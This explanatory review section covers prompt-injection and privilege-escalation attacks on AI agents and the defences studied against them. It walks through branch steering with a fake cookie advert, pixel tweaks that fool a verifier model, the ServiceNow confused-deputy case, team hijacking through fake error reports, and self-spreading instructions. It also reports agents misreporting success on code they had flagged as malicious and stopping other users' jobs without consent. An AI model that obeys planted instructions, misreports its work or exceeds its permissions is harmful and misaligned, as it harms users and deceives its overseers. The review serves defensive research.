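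Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have a similar problem, since they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working normally. The system is a research prototype, and the other results in this section also come from simulated tasks, so they do not show how well such designs protect people using commercial browsers and assistants.

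### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's protection against corrupted data depends on someone writing good security policies and keeping them up to date. Its designers list this as a limitation. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, and one that is too strict keeps interrupting the user for approval. Willison expects people who receive many such requests to start agreeing to all of them. He says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself, even after two decades of working with application security.

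CapLite avoids some of this work by deriving its rules automatically from tool descriptions. For example, a tool whose description begins with "send" or "pay" counts as a write, and the code blocks any tool it cannot classify. But the rules are rigid, so CapLite has to ask the user whenever a recipient or an amount appears only in a document. Xu and colleagues counted each such question as a failed task.

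### Corrupted data within the permitted steps

An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Many websites ask visitors to accept cookies, so a planner will usually include a step for finding the cookie notice and clicking it. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The reader reports the advertisement's position, the agent clicks it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's website.

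CaMeL's policies are difficult to apply to agents that work by clicking on a screen. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement.

Foerster and colleagues tried two checks instead. One compares what the reader reports with the web page's underlying code. The other has a different vision model confirm the reader's answer, which again relies on variety among models. They also designed an attack to exploit the limits of each check. To attack the second, they made small changes to the pixels of an advertisement so that the reader would give a plausible explanation and coordinates that matched its instructions. This left the other model little basis for rejecting the answer.

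*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that relies on permissions instead. It gives each branch of the plan its own list of permitted websites and tools, which nothing on the screen can extend. The agent could still click the fake cookie notice, but it could not follow it to a website outside the list. If the plan needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, the system asks the user for it before starting.

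## Teams of specialised agents and how a compromise spreads

In the planner-and-reader designs, ordinary code controls what passes between the models. Many products instead run a team of agents that send each other requests more freely as a task develops. Each agent is a model with its own tools and a narrow job, such as reading support tickets, updating records or sending email.

Dividing work among specialised agents is meant to limit the damage from an attack. If an agent can only read tickets, an attacker who takes it over should be able to do no more than that. This protection fails if the agent can get a more powerful one to act for it. Security specialists call the more powerful agent a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which an agent without a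 permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a household with one agent that can only search the web and another that can unlock doors. An instruction planted in a search result can make the search agent ask the lock agent to open a door. The attack works even though each agent has only the permissions its job requires.

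### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can work together. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that text in a ticket could lead the agent reading it to enlist a more powerful agent.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two ServiceNow agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then planted an instruction in a ticket belonging to an ordinary user, who could open tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into it, where the user could read them. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator's role or emailed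 data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Three default settings allowed the agents to find each other. The language models on offer supported "agent discovery", agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and every published agent was discoverable. The agents also ran by default with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, and this determined how much damage they could do. Each agent's narrow job therefore limited its tools but not whose access it used. David C recommends the opposite rule, under which a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

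ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. He called the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", according to The Hacker News (2025).

Costello recommends that a person approve each use of any tool that can change records or send email, and that companies keep the setting that overrides such approval turned off. Companies should also put agents with different tasks in separate teams, so that a harmless agent cannot contact a powerful one. An attacker could then misuse only one team's tools. Finally, he recommends monitoring agents for departures from their original task, a service AppOmni sells. AppOmni (2025) announced its monitoring product for ServiceNow agents the same month. Costello gives no success rates, so his report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

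### Hijacking a team through its own reports

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measures how often a similar attack succeeds against teams built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using four models from OpenAI and Google. In the main test, a user asked the team to look at an attacker's web page that imitated an error report. One agent passed the report on, and the team treated it as reliable and ran the attacker's program to fix the reported problem.

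The researchers ran 60 trials for most combinations of team and model. They report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the type of team, compared with 0% to 1% for ordinary prompt injections. (Simple averages of their figures for each model are higher, at 49% to 77%.)

A model's own refusals gave little protection. When a user directly asked teams running on GPT-4o to run this kind of program, they refused 72% of the time and never ran it, but the hijacking attack succeeded against GPT-4o teams 58% to 90% of the time. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but then reported success to the coordinating agent, which had the coding agent run the program.

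All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the attack exploited agents' trust in each other's reports, and the ServiceNow agents showed similar trust a year later.

### How agents are connected

Dividing work among agents does stop some attacks. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried two existing attacks on teams of agents. The attacks had succeeded 37% to 77% of the time against single agents, but neither made a team carry out a harmful action. In the case they examined, the planted command reached the agent that read the web page but went no further.

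The researchers then tailored an attack to each team's layout, meaning which agents can communicate with which. The attacker could plant content only where an outward-facing agent would find it, and the target was an agent that could run commands but had no outside contact. The table gives average success rates for harmful commands across three frameworks and three models.

| Layout | Connections | Attacks that succeeded |
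|---|---|---|
| Star | One central agent connects all the others | 61% |
| Tree | Agents report upwards through branches | 57% |
| Ring | Each agent passes work to the next, in a loop | 53% |
| Chain | Each agent passes work to the next, in a line | 49% |
| Mesh | Many agents communicate directly | 48% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the central agent in a star layout relays an instruction with little change, while in a chain or mesh more agents reword or filter it. The attacker's knowledge of the layout mattered much more than the layout itself. With GPT-4o, harmful commands succeeded 40% to 54% of the time when the attacker took the layout into account and 2% to 8% when the attacker ignored it. Keeping the layout secret is a weak defence because the researchers could usually infer it from the team's answers to ordinary users.

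Other studies only partly agree about which layouts are safest. *BlindGuard* (2025) also found that attacks spread slowly in a chain and that a star is high-risk. But *Topology Matters* (2025) cites earlier work that found fully connected teams especially vulnerable. The studies may be measuring different things. Extra connections could help an attacker influence many agents while making it harder to get an exact command to a particular agent.

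Liang and colleagues also built a defence that checks for signs of manipulation and removes permissions from agents it no longer classes as trusted. In tests with one framework and one model, it reduced the average attack success rate to 5.2%. These tests used their existing attack, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can also plant an instruction that tells each agent to pass it on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Morris-II, an early experiment with simulated email assistants. A malicious email made an assistant copy the email's instructions, along with private information, into messages it wrote to others. Over a chain of 20 assistants, they kept copying the instructions and leaking data nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to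 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested newer models. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread by private message. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief by the end.

A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless beliefs, such as a concern for whales, generally spread more easily. When the infected agent could reach the others only through an intermediary agent, the belief usually failed to get past the intermediary. This supports separating outward-facing agents from powerful ones.

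In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory between meetings, except for what they had saved in files. The instructions now asked for an action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source. If an infected agent meets n others and infects each with probability p, it infects an average of

new infections = n × p

The instructions spread through a large network if this number is above 1. When an agent had saved them in the file that sets its goals at the start of every session, p was 55%, so two meetings were enough to bring the number above 1. When the agent had saved them in another file, p was 17%, so it would need six meetings. Developers could therefore slow the spread by preventing agents from editing the file that sets their goals.

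GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. The researchers also failed to spread instructions by text alone through a simulated social network, and found no sign that any had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. They consider the risk "real but currently limited".

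### Teams of different models

Building a team from different models might stop a manipulated agent from misleading the rest. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested this with panels of three models that answered difficult mathematics questions, read each other's answers and revised their own over five rounds. They counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong on questions that all the honest members had answered correctly at first.

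| Panel | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% |
| Two honest copies and one malicious copy | 30.8% |
| One honest copy, one malicious copy and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% |

The different model helped, but perhaps because it was better at mathematics. It was also one of the two honest members in the last row, so part of the improvement may come from its own reliability. The same change helped less with GPT-4.1, reducing the loss from 9.1% to 5.4%.

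Using a different model for one member of the panel lowered accuracy when that model was malicious. The honest members of a panel of three Llama copies ended with 42% of answers correct. With gpt-oss-120b in place of one copy, the honest members ended with 71% correct if it was honest and 22% if it was malicious.

Other results are mixed too. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that using different models for different roles did not produce the expected variety in teams that wrote code, assessed job applicants or reviewed papers. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that mixing models made one model 17% to 79% less open to influence from the others, but another more so. As with correlated errors, a developer would have to test the particular combination of models. None of these studies tested whether a mixed team prevents one agent from borrowing another's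 permissions.

### Unsafe conduct without an attacker

Teams can also act less safely than a single agent when there is no outside attacker. Two studies from late 2026 examined this.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 had sepsis, a program that kept to the budget could catch at most half of them.

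The teams tended to sacrifice more patients to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about five with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A safety test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, may therefore be a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

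Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but four points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

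Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety document and one coder served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. The lead's broad access conflicts with giving every agent narrow permissions, because an attacker who compromised the lead could alter the entire project. A safer-looking arrangement, in which coders reported concerns to a manager who could read but not edit files, did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

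*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

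Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. They could do this because every agent's tools worked on all users' jobs. Limiting each agent to its own user's jobs would prevent this, but it might not improve the overall result, since runs with such interference usually scored higher.

The best remedy depended on the setting. Adding a team lead improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead complete group orders and bookings hardly helped. Under that rule, 47.4% of previously failed runs with Opus 5 respected a user's particular request, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the change. A software check that made the agent read its unread messages before completing the order raised this to 73.1%. A single coordinator also did better than the teams, but it holds every user's requests, so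 an attacker who compromised it could reach all of them.

### What one compromised agent can reach

The damage from a compromised agent depends on its *credentials*, the digital keys that let it use tools and data, and on what other agents will do for it:

reach = actions its own credentials allow + further actions other agents will take at its request

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The finance agent's credentials are valid, so the payment goes through.

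Suppose the company has three agents. The mail agent can read 500 messages, the records agent can read or change 1,000 customer records (2,000 actions), and the finance agent can pay 50 suppliers. An attacker compromises the mail agent while it is summarising three invoices.

| Arrangement | Actions within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|
| All three agents share one set of credentials | 2,550 |
| Separate credentials, but the other agents accept any request | 2,550 |
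| Separate credentials, and only the records agent accepts any request | 2,500 |
| Separate credentials, and no agent does more for the mail agent than the mail agent could do itself | 500 |
| As above, with temporary credentials for the three invoices only | 3 |

Separate credentials make no difference in the second row, because the mail agent can borrow the others' permissions. The number of actions is also only a rough measure of harm, since cutting off the finance agent removes just 50 actions, but all of them are payments.

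In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) made a similar comparison in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions and 2,000 random scenarios. When agents shared one broad credential, a compromised agent could always take all 8,100 actions. When a separate program narrowed the credentials each time one agent gave work to another, a compromised agent could take an average of 1.5. Adding more tools and data would increase the number of actions available with the shared credential, but not with the narrowed ones. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to answer.

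Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The figure of 1.5 reflects how small they made the simulated tasks. They used scripted agents instead of real models, but this matters little because the program enforces the limits whatever a model writes. But the protection fails if an attacker who steals an agent's credentials can also impersonate that agent.

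They also found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents, had no such limits by default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, had some limits, such as credentials that expire and work on only one server, but did not narrow them when one agent delegated to another. A developer who divides an assistant into specialised agents therefore has to add these limits separately.
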